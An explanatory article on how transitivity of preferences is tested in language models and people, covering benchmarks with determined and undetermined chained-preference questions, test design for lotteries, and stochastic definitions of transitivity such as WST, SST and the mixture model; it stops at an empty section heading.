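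Tak and colleagues also printed a trace for a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, produced under the same neutral conditions. The reasoning and the answer both ended in "Indifferent" in that trace. They selected these examples to show how emotional prompts change a model's reasoning, so the examples aren't evidence of how often mismatches occur.

### Whether the written reasoning led to the answer

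Even when reasoning and answer agree, the reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The evidence on this point is mixed.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of models that work with both images and text, compares the answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer. When the final answer reversed the earlier one, the model had typically restarted the task after its reasoning ended and answered from the image. Only 34% of the reasoning texts gave an explicit answer, so the comparison gives a minimum count of such reversals. In Qwen3's reply, the answer B comes directly after the reasoning, with no written second attempt.

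Some written steps appear to have little effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for steps whose text did not match the model's internal signals of its answer. Replacing one common type of mismatched step changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it by more. These steps are hard to recognise from the text. Three language models that saw only the written reasoning put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category.

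Other written steps do influence the answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the details in a model's reasoning concerned irrelevant objects, and above 97% when fewer than a fifth did. That correlation alone could mean a wrong answer was already shaping the reasoning, but blocking the model's attention to the words about irrelevant or relevant objects also changed accuracy dramatically. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models often treat irrelevant visual details as supporting evidence, much as ChatGPT treated the computer.

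ChatGPT mentioned the computer before it gave its conclusion in both transitivity answers. Because language models generate text in order, this mention could have steered it towards "no preference". ChatGPT may also have already been likely to give that conclusion and mentioned the computer as a justification. Replacing the sentence about the computer and letting the model continue would help distinguish these possibilities, but Tang and Kejriwal did not test this.

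## Scored tests: benchmarks, longer chains and missing links

Researchers can tell how often a model fails from several hundred answers, but not from two. A program can work out the right answer to each question from the stated preferences, so they can generate any number of questions, lengthen the chains, and add questions that the stated preferences don't settle.

### Transitivity in the STEER benchmark

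Raman and colleagues divided economic rationality into 64 elements for their 2024 benchmark, STEER, including "transitivity over lotteries". Some elements depend on others. For example, maximising utility depends on transitivity.

For 49 of the elements, they prompted a language model to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions, an average of 500 per element. They checked a tenth of these (2,450) by hand. The questions vary in difficulty (called "grade level" in the benchmark) and in subject, such as finance or medicine.

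With 500 questions, the margin of error on a model's score is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way. Even if all 50 hand-checked questions for an element were sound, up to about 6% of the others could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

A multiple-choice version of Tang and Kejriwal's watch prompt might offer four options: bet A, bet C, no preference, and not enough information. A program could then mark the reply, and random guessing would score 25%.

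Raman and colleagues tested 14 models and found that those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. That finding is now mainly of historical interest. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) measured the risk preferences of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They first checked that each model was competent enough for its choices to be meaningful. STEER's transitivity questions were one of five parts of this check, with a cutoff of 95% accuracy. Fish and colleagues call their cutoffs lenient, so they evidently expected a capable model to get nearly all of these questions right.

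*STEER-ME*, a successor to STEER, covers 58 elements of microeconomic reasoning in settings without strategic interaction. It adapts handwritten templates to produce new questions, which is useful because models may have seen older ones in training. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on six fields, from psychology to game theory. Its tests include deductive reasoning, framing effects and the sunk cost fallacy, but not transitivity.

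### How to find the right answer

To answer any question about a chain of strict preferences, you can draw an arrow for each stated preference, from the preferred option to the other one. You then check whether following the arrows from one of the two options in the question leads to the other.

- If a path leads from X to Y, the person must prefer X to Y.
- If a path leads from Y to X, the person must prefer Y to X.
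- If there is no path in either direction, the question is undetermined.

Take five bets, A to E. Each gives a 50% chance of a computer and a 50% chance of some other prize, which is different in every bet. A person says, in this order, that they prefer D to E, A to B, C to D, and B to D. The arrows form two lines that meet at D:

A → B → D → E

C → D

The arrows lead from A to B, then to D, then to E, so the person prefers A to E. By transitivity, A ≻ B and B ≻ D give A ≻ D. Adding D ≻ E gives A ≻ E.

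Which of A and C do they prefer? From A, the arrows lead to B, D and E, but never to C. From C, they lead to D and E, but never to A. The question is undetermined. Two rankings show that it really is open, because both agree with everything the person said:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E
- C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ E

The same argument works in general. If no path leads from A to C or from C to A, adding an arrow between them in either direction can't complete a loop. Any finite set of options whose arrows contain no loop can be put in a single order, so the stated preferences fit a ranking with either option above the other.

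The person's statements determine eight of the ten possible pairs in this example, leaving A with C and B with C open. Four of the eight are stated directly, and the other four can only be inferred by chaining statements together.

If the person is indifferent between two options, a two-way arrow connects them. A path of only two-way arrows means indifference, while a path with at least one ordinary arrow means strict preference. If an ordinary arrow is part of a loop, the stated preferences are intransitive and the question has no valid answer.

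A model can settle a determined question by finding one path, but to establish that a question is undetermined it must rule out every path in both directions. A model that stops searching too early and answers "unknown" will get determined questions wrong and undetermined ones right. A model that always names one of the two options will get every undetermined question wrong. A test needs both types of question to detect both errors.

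### Long chains among many comparisons

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested both types of question on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and open-weight OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They gave the models a list of pairwise preferences among 100 objects and asked which of two objects was preferred. Each model answered 30 questions of each type, without worked examples.

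A program generated the preferences by linking objects at random, always in a direction that agreed with a hidden ranking of all 100 objects, so the lists contained no cycles. Each list had 50, 80 or 150 comparisons. In determined questions, the chain between the two objects had a length of nine, except in tests that varied the length. An answer to an undetermined question counted as correct only if it indicated that the preference could not be determined.

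The basic version of the prompt asked which object was preferred, without mentioning that the answer might be unknown. The models gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Determined, 50 comparisons | Determined, 80 | Determined, 150 | Undetermined, 50 comparisons | Undetermined, 80 | Undetermined, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 63 | 50 |
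| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 50 comparisons, all four models found every chain. With 150, Gemini and Claude still did, but GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B missed most of them. Thirty questions are enough to make this difference clear. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 17% accuracy runs from about 7% to 34%, while the interval for a score of 30 out of 30 starts at about 89%.

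Shorter chains were easier to find. Among 150 comparisons, GPT-5.2 found 17% of the chains of length nine, 80% of those of length five and all of those of length three. OSS-120B found 23%, 73% and 100%. All four models handled the shortest chains without error, even though these were at least as long as the one in the prompts that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and the models had to pick them out of a much longer list. These models could therefore link two preferences, but they had difficulty searching for a long path through many comparisons.

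### Two opposite ways to fail

Claude and Gemini often named a preferred object when no chain connected the two objects. Hosseini and colleagues sorted these wrong answers by the assumption behind them. In 87% of Claude's wrong answers and 30% of Gemini's, the model compared how the two objects ranked against the others, for example by counting how many objects each was preferred to. In another 30% of Gemini's, the model assumed that the question or the list contained a typo, for example by inventing a link that completed a chain.

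Counting wins is a reasonable way to guess, but it doesn't establish what the stated preferences imply, which was the question. In the example with five bets, A beats three other bets and C beats only two, so a person who ranked all five might well put A above C. But the second ranking above shows that C can still be the better bet. The lists in the experiment also came from a hidden ranking, so an object with many wins was more likely to be near the top.

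In the remaining cases, 40% for Gemini and 13% for Claude, the response correctly stated that there was no chain but still chose an object, which was the wrong answer. The basic prompt may have encouraged this, because it called for a single word and didn't include "unknown" as a possible reply.

GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake. They searched only part of the list and concluded too soon that the objects could not be compared. Their near-perfect scores on undetermined questions are therefore less impressive than they look. Suppose half of the questions are undetermined, and that whenever GPT-5.2 missed a chain among 150 comparisons it answered that the preference was unknown. Only 54% of its "unknown" answers would then be correct:

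0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.83) ≈ 0.54

Gemini's "unknown" answers would all be correct under the same conditions, because it never missed a chain. But a third of the preferences it reported would have no basis in the list.

Hosseini and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, so it may also have missed some chains because it didn't search for long enough.

### What happens when "not enough information" is an option

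A multiple-choice version of the same questions included the option that there was not enough information to decide. All four models then answered every undetermined question correctly, at every length of list. But three of them did worse on the determined questions. These are the percentages of correct answers with 150 comparisons and chains of length nine:

| Model | Determined, basic prompt | Determined, multiple choice | Undetermined, basic prompt | Undetermined, multiple choice | Average, basic prompt | Average, multiple choice |
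|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 | 57 | 55 |
| OSS-120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 55 |

A model that chose "not enough information" every time would average 50%, so GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B barely beat a fixed reply in either format. Gemini could evidently already tell the two types of question apart and only lacked an answer option to report the difference. Claude's case is less clear, because the extra option stopped it from inventing preferences but also led it to give up on two thirds of the chains it had found under the basic prompt.

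The multiple-choice format would have appeared to solve the problem completely if the test had included only undetermined questions, and to only do harm if it had included only determined ones.

Hosseini and colleagues repeated the undetermined questions with statements that each named the best object in a small set instead of comparing two objects. If F is the best of F, G and H, then F ≻ G and F ≻ H, so the model had to work out these pairwise preferences before looking for a path. With 30 objects and 50 such statements, Claude recognised none of the undetermined questions and Gemini recognised 20%, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B recognised all of them. With multiple choice, every model again scored 100%.

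Allowing the model to answer that no solution existed also made a difference in a task that involved assigning ten houses to ten owners. In some cases, every possible assignment left some group of owners able to trade among themselves so that at least one gained and none lost. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 24 of 30 such cases as having no solution when the prompt allowed that answer, and none when it didn't.

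### Ranked lists and bundles

The models had less trouble with complete rankings, which give the whole order, so there is no chain to find. All four models always correctly identified which of two objects ranked higher in lists of 50 and 100 objects. With 200 objects, their accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%.

Hosseini and colleagues then shortened the lists, so that some objects had no place in the ranking, and asked about two unlisted objects. The prompt for these questions included the instruction to answer "if known". The results showed no clear pattern. GPT-5.2 identified the answer as unknown 43% of the time in the smallest set, with 50 objects in total, and every time in the two larger sets. OSS-120B's rate fell from 100% with 50 objects to 22% with 200. The models did worst when given four objects to rank, two of them unlisted, where the correct response was to rank only the listed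 two. Gemini did this at most 20% of the time, and the other three models never did.

Comparisons between bundles of objects are the most relevant to lotteries. Suppose a person ranks a car first, then a computer, a TV and an egg. They should prefer a car and a TV to a computer and an egg, because the car beats the computer and the TV beats the egg. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they prefer a car and an egg to a computer and a TV, because it doesn't show how much more they value the car than the computer, or the TV than the egg.

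If each bundle is replaced by a bet with an even chance of either item, the logic is the same. Any utilities that agree with the ranking make a bet on a car or a TV better than a bet on a computer or an egg:

½u(car) + ½u(TV) > ½u(computer) + ½u(egg)

For the other pair, the answer depends on the utilities. With the values used in the first section (1 for the car, 0.6 for the computer, 0.4 for the TV and 0 for the egg), both bets have an expected utility of 0.5. Raising the computer's utility to 0.7 makes the bet on a computer or a TV better, and lowering it to 0.5 makes the bet on a car or an egg better.

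The models almost always chose a bundle even when the ranking did not determine which was better. Hosseini and colleagues tested four models on complete rankings, shortened rankings and rankings with ties, giving 12 combinations of model and ranking type. Accuracy on determined comparisons was 100% in 11 combinations and 85% in the other, but accuracy on undetermined comparisons never exceeded 20%. In at least 80% of responses to undetermined comparisons, the model chose the bundle that contained the best item. All four models did so even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20.

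Few responses presented this rule as an assumption, and counting those that did as correct would raise a model's accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. The list format didn't cause the errors either. When the researchers presented the ranking to GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B as a story about someone choosing a meal, the models recognised at most 2% of the open comparisons as open, but answered all the matching determined ones correctly.

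One weakness of these questions is the wording of the "Can't decide" option. The prompt told the model to give that reply if there was "no preference", which suggests indifference. A model could reasonably suppose that the person does prefer one of the bundles even though the ranking doesn't reveal which. The multiple-choice wording, "not enough information to decide", is clearer. However, the ambiguity can't explain why models so confidently gave a definite answer based on a rule that nobody had stated.

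When models could write and run programs, they no longer made the mistakes that long lists had caused on determined questions. But they answered every undetermined question about bundles and rankings incorrectly, because they built the same assumptions into their programs.

### From objects to lotteries

Hosseini and colleagues' questions don't involve probabilities. Most concern numbered objects in a problem about allocating items, and the prompt describes the model as an expert in algorithms. The results show how models follow chains of preferences in general, but not how a prize shared by several bets affects them. The scores also describe older models. Fish and colleagues include later versions of GPT and Gemini, which may search long lists better.

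Replacing the objects with lotteries also changes which answers are correct. A chain of stated preferences still determines the answer, but a question can now have an answer without one, because independence can connect bets that no chain connects. Suppose a user says only that they prefer a bet on a car or a computer to a bet on a TV or a computer, where all bets have even chances. They then ask about a bet on a car or an egg and a bet on a TV or an egg. Their statement mentions neither of these bets, but by independence it implies that they prefer a car to a TV, and therefore the bet on a car or an egg to the bet on a TV or an egg. A test that marked "not enough information" as the right answer would penalise a model for reasoning correctly.

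A general rule takes all four axioms into account. Each lottery is a list of probabilities, so one lottery can be subtracted from another, outcome by outcome. Stating L ≻ M amounts to stating that L − M has a positive value when each outcome's difference is multiplied by its utility and the results are added up. If all the stated preferences are strict and consistent with expected utility theory, X ≻ Y follows from them exactly when

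X − Y = c₁(L₁ − M₁) + c₂(L₂ − M₂) + … + cₖ(Lₖ − Mₖ)

for some numbers c₁, …, cₖ that are zero or more, with at least one above zero. A chain of two preferences is the simplest case:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

In the egg example, the difference between the two bets in the question is a 50% chance of a car minus a 50% chance of a TV. The bets in the user's statement have the same difference, so the rule holds with c₁ = 1. Standard linear programming software can find suitable numbers or show that none exist. A question about two different lotteries is undetermined if neither X − Y nor Y − X fits the formula.

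The five bets in the earlier example don't need this calculation. All five offer the same chance of a computer, and each has one other prize, so the path procedure gives the same answers as the general rule.

### Designing a lottery version

No published test appears to combine chained preferences between lotteries with undetermined questions. A sound version could start from three bets and four possible replies: bet A, bet C, equally good, and not enough information. Changing the user's statements changes which reply is right:

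| The user's preferences | Right reply about A and C |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C | Bet A |
| C ≻ B and B ≻ A | Bet C |
| A ~ B and B ≻ C | Bet A |
| A ~ B and B ~ C | Equally good |
| A ≻ B and C ≻ B | Not enough information |
| B ≻ A and B ≻ C | Not enough information |

The last two rows are controls for the first two and assume bets for which independence doesn't determine the answer, such as the household bets. Each row mentions the same three bets in the same number of statements, so a model can't use length to identify an undetermined question. For longer chains, removing one link creates a control. In the example with five bets, the question about A and E becomes undetermined without B ≻ D. Scores for determined and undetermined questions should stay separate, since an average can hide the opposite errors that GPT-5.2 and Claude made.

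"Equally good" and "not enough information" need to be separate options because "no preference" can mean either. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether an object was among a person's top choices when the cutoff fell in the middle of a tied group that included it. GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, OSS-120B 30% and Gemini never. When asked to list the top choices and then answer yes or no, each model answered yes at least 90% of the time.

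Tests should vary the order of the statements, because a chain is easier to follow when its links appear in sequence. They should also vary the order and labels of the bets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that many models give different weights to two identical investment portfolios when their labels or positions change. If the right answer always came first, a model that habitually picks the first option would appear to understand transitivity. The format of the probabilities may also matter. Song and colleagues found few transitivity failures in their choice tests, but the most occurred when the chances of winning were given as percentages.

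Some of the stated preferences should go against common sense, as in the watch prompt. This can greatly affect accuracy, as results from arithmetic show. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) asked models whether a number was divisible by six, then asked again under an imaginary assumption about the number. GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes on the direct questions but was wrong more than 25% of the time under the assumption, while GPT-4 did well on both. A preference test can do something similar by asking each question twice with the goods swapped, so that common sense supports the right answer in one version and opposes it in the other.

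The tests should also include both bets that share a prize and bets that don't. The experiments on distraction suggest that a common prize such as the computer could lower accuracy, and comparing the two kinds of bets would measure by how much. With the household bets, a model can also cancel out the computer and compare the remaining goods, but when the bets share no prizes, it has only the chain of preferences to use. For example, bet A might offer a car or a coffee, bet B a TV or a watch, and bet C an egg or a diamond. A user who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, even if a diamond is the prize they want most.

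Finally, each question needs several answers from the same model. Hosseini and colleagues took one answer per question, which is enough to estimate an average over many questions but doesn't show whether a model answers any one of them consistently. Fish and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times and swapped the order of the two lotteries in half of the repetitions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair of items in both orders under four wordings and samples all eight versions repeatedly.

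Suppose a model scores 90% on 30 questions about lotteries, each asked ten times. It may have failed the same three questions every time, perhaps because they share a confusing feature, or failed every question about once in ten tries. Asking each question only once would give roughly the same score in both cases.

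## Defining transitivity when choices vary

When a language model picks gamble A over gamble B in seven conversations and B in three, it isn't clear which choice shows the model's preference. The transitivity axiom doesn't settle this, because it applies to preferences that an agent either has or lacks, not to how often the agent acts on them.

Psychologists had already found this problem in people. Tversky (1969) noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. They may have a fixed preference and sometimes choose against it by mistake, or their preferences may shift from one occasion to the next. Either kind of variation can make a person's choices look cyclic even if their preferences never were.

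Researchers therefore restate the axiom in terms of choice probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that an agent chooses A when offered A and B. If the agent has to pick one, P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1. The three definitions below differ in what they assume about why choices vary.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) treats an option as preferred if the agent chooses it at least half the time:

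If P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires that if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. This must hold for any three options, in any order. An agent satisfies WST if it has one fixed ranking and makes random mistakes less than half the time on each pair, even if mistakes are more common on some pairs than others. The size of a majority doesn't matter, so a choice rate of 51% counts the same as 100%.

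Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) does take the size into account. Under the same two conditions, it requires

P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) suits an agent that makes fewer mistakes as the difference in utility grows. In the logit model, a common random utility model, an agent chooses the better option 73% of the time when its utility is one unit higher and 88% of the time when two units higher. If A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C, then A is two units better than C, so the agent should choose A over C more often than it chooses A over B or B over C.

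Sensible preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST). Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person who is torn between trips to Paris and Rome and picks each half the time. This person always chooses Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but still chooses Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time. SST would require the person to choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris every time.

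### The mixture model

The mixture model of transitive preference (MMTP) assumes that the agent follows a complete ranking in every choice, but that the ranking can change between choices. If θ(R) is the probability that ranking R applies, then

P(A, B) = the sum of θ(R) over all rankings R that place A above B.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week. The student always offers two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). The adviser picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day:

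- Monday: A is closest, then B, then C.
- Wednesday: B is closest, then C, then A.
- Friday: C is closest, then A, then B.

A person who always prefers the nearer place may rank three places, A, B and C, differently depending on where she starts. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST), even though her ranking was transitive every time. In voting theory this is the Condorcet paradox, in which three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

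A mixture can't produce every set of rates, however. Suppose the agent ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Each condition fails 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, A is above C. In general,

P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. For up to five options, MMTP holds exactly when every set of three options satisfies the inequality in every order. With six or more, MMTP also requires further conditions.

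### How the definitions can disagree

Song and colleagues point out that neither WST nor MMTP implies the other. These four sets of rates show the differences:

| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | WST | SST | MMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

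With rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45, the agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C less than half the time, which breaks WST. MMTP only requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. One mixture that gives exactly these rates is:

- A ≻ B ≻ C, 45% of the time
- B ≻ C ≻ A, 15% of the time
- C ≻ A ≻ B, 15% of the time
- C ≻ B ≻ A, 25% of the time

The rankings that place A above B add up to 45% + 15% = 60%, and the other two rates are calculated the same way.

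If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are 0.9 and P(A, C) is 0.55, the majority choice in each pair fits the order A, B, C, so WST holds. MMTP fails because it requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.8. But an agent with the fixed ranking A ≻ B ≻ C would produce these rates if it made mistakes 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 45% of the time on A and C.

Breaking MMTP therefore does not prove that preferences are intransitive, and neither does breaking WST. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two advisers and say that only the second, with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, may be irrational. Birnbaum derives the same three rates from a single transitive ranking with occasional mistakes.

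Satisfying the definitions doesn't prove much on its own either. An agent that tosses a coin for every choice will choose each option in a pair at a rate of 0.5, which satisfies all three definitions.

The definitions are much harder to satisfy when there are more options. For three options, 75% of all possible sets of rates satisfy WST and 67% satisfy MMTP. For five options, Song and colleagues report 12% and 5%. Five options form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of majority choices, and 120 of them match a ranking of the options, which gives the 12% for WST.

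### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle. Each pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points. Tversky expected some people to choose by a simple rule:

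- If the chances look alike, take the larger prize.
- If the chances clearly differ, take the better chance.

Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because the chances in each pair look alike. But the chance of winning is about 17 points higher for e than for a, so the person prefers e to a, which completes a cycle. Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed each chance only as the black part of a disc, to make small differences in chance hard to see.

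He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. He invited back the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. This criterion was lenient, because a student with the transitive ranking e ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d would meet it, as would about one in six students who chose by tossing a coin.

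Over five weekly sessions, the eight students chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. They played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Six of the eight broke WST, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another student described the rule almost exactly when interviewed afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

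Tversky was testing whether he could reliably produce intransitive choices, not measuring how common they are. In a separate group of 36 unselected students, 13 met the lenient criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he spaced the gambles further apart by doubling the steps in the chance of winning.

### Variation without intransitive preferences

Tversky's statistical test rejected WST for five of the eight students, but it relied on a distribution that does not apply when the best-fitting rates lie on the boundary of what WST allows. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation, although a Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion.

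Regenwetter and colleagues objected mainly to WST itself, since a person whose ranking changes can violate it without ever having cyclic preferences. They tested Tversky's data against MMTP instead. The student with the 15% rate chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so MMTP requires a rate of at least 30% for a over e, or six of the 20 choices. The student chose a in three. This requirement is one of the 20 triangle inequalities that apply to five gambles. The student's rates broke six of them, but by amounts small enough to arise by chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students departed significantly from MMTP.

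The same was true of most other data. Regenwetter and colleagues analysed 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unselected students, using prizes adjusted for inflation and two further sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 23 fitted MMTP perfectly and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly.

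Their experiment also shows why counting cycles can mislead. They combined each student's answers into 20 rounds and counted the intransitive sets of three gambles. The two data sets that significantly violated MMTP had counts of 29 and 46, but another with a count of 55 did not violate it. Someone who is nearly indifferent between several gambles will produce many cycles by chance when forced to choose.

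These results show that MMTP can account for most of the data, but not that people's preferences were transitive. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but Regenwetter and colleagues drew those violations at random from all the rates that MMTP excludes. The test can't detect intransitive preferences that produce rates MMTP permits. Birnbaum gives the example of a person whose preferences form one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and a transitive ranking otherwise. The two cycles cancel out in the rates, which satisfy both WST and MMTP.

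### Separating mistakes from preferences

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses repeated questions to estimate how often people make mistakes. It assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. So if someone gives two different answers to the same question in one session, at least one of them must be a mistake.

Suppose a person truly prefers A to B in a proportion p of sessions and makes a mistake on this pair with probability e. Then:

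- Probability of two different answers = 2e(1 − e)
- Probability of choosing A twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

If the person's two answers differ in 18% of sessions, the error rate e is 0.1. If the person also chooses A both times in 65% of sessions, the probability p that they truly prefer A in a given session is 0.8. With three pairs of gambles, the same method estimates how often the person has each of the six possible rankings and each of the two possible cycles.

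In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) applied this model to unselected students' choices between Tversky's gambles. They estimated that about 5% of 417 students had intransitive preferences among gambles a, c and e. With prizes 100 times as large, the estimate was about 1% of 327 students. Most students preferred the better chance of winning. These students saw the chances as numbers, which may have made the differences harder to ignore than on Tversky's discs.

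Birnbaum found more intransitivity with other gambles. In one set, X pays $15 with probability 2/3 and $3 otherwise, Y always pays $10, and Z pays $27 with probability 1/3 and $5 otherwise. If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore chooses in a cycle. In an experiment with 30 sessions, seven of 22 participants showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, though not all of them cycled in this direction.

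One of the seven began with mostly transitive choices but made choices that formed the same cycle throughout the last eight sessions. Averaged over all 30 sessions, this person's choice rates for the gambles above satisfied both WST and the triangle inequality, so the rates alone would have hidden the change.

Birnbaum also objects that Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test treats each answer as independent of the others. In his experiment, 12 of the 22 participants significantly violated this assumption. The objection is weaker for language models when researchers ask each question in a new conversation, as Song and colleagues did, because the model has no record of its earlier answers. But the true-and-error model needs a session during which a preference could stay fixed, and separate conversations have nothing like one.

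Three of the 22 participants departed significantly from that model. One of them was the person who switched to a cycle, whose repeated choices are nevertheless hard to dismiss as mistakes.

### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to test whether apparent cycles are due to noise. People generally choose more slowly and less consistently when two options are close in value, so if noise caused the cycles, most of them should include at least one slow choice. They checked this in two existing lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. On average, 54% of each participant's WST violations in one experiment and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices.

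Their full method tests each pair separately and identifies a preference for A over B if, at every time limit, the person has chosen A within the limit at least as often as B. An overall majority for A isn't enough if the person's fastest choices favour B. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), the method confirmed 19% of WST violations in one experiment and 40% in the other as genuine cycles. For the rest, it could not identify every preference involved, so they may or may not be due to noise.

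In many of these cycles, people made a series of small trade-offs but reversed their preference when the differences added up. As Tversky had predicted, some participants repeatedly accepted a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly larger prize, then gave up the larger prize for a much better chance. But in the most frequent cycle in the experiment with 60 participants, people chose the better chance when the lotteries were similar and the larger prize when they differed widely.

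Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain the confirmed cycles, even if the preferences change from choice to choice. This is the strongest evidence of the three against treating all intransitive choices as noise, but it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If people noticed a larger prize sooner than a better chance of winning, for example, fast choices could favour the prize for reasons other than strength of preference.

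### Bayes factors

A significance test can count against a model of transitivity but can't provide evidence for it. A Bayes factor can do both, by comparing how well two models predict the same data:

Bayes factor for WST = probability of the data under WST ÷ probability of the data under an unconstrained model

The unconstrained model allows any choice rate for any pair. Neither model specifies exact rates, so each probability is an average over all the rates its model allows. The Bayes factor for MMTP has the same form.

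Song and colleagues, who applied both definitions to Llama models' choices between Tversky's gambles, use these thresholds:

- Above 3.16: substantial evidence for the transitive model.
- Below 0.316: substantial evidence for the unconstrained model, which they count as a violation.
- In between: inconclusive.

A Bayes factor of 5 for WST means that the data are five times as probable under WST as under the unconstrained model. WST is five times as likely to be true as the unconstrained model only if the two were equally likely to begin with.

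If all rates are equally likely before the test, the Bayes factor is the probability that the rates satisfy the definition given the data, divided by the same probability before the data. For five options, the probability for WST starts at about 0.12, so if the data raise it to 0.60, the Bayes factor is about 5.

Since no probability can exceed 1, each Bayes factor has a maximum. With five options, the maximum is about 8.5 for WST and 20 for MMTP. With three options, it is only 1.33 for WST and 1.5 for MMTP, so no amount of data could reach the threshold of 3.16. Researchers therefore need more than three options to get positive evidence of transitivity from this method.

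Because MMTP starts with a low probability, the data can provide "substantial evidence" for it and still leave it unlikely. For five options, the Bayes factor passes the 3.16 threshold once the data raise the probability of MMTP from 5% to about 16%. Under the same starting assumption, that leaves a probability of about 84% that the agent's true rates break MMTP.

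## Do models' own choices between gambles form an order?

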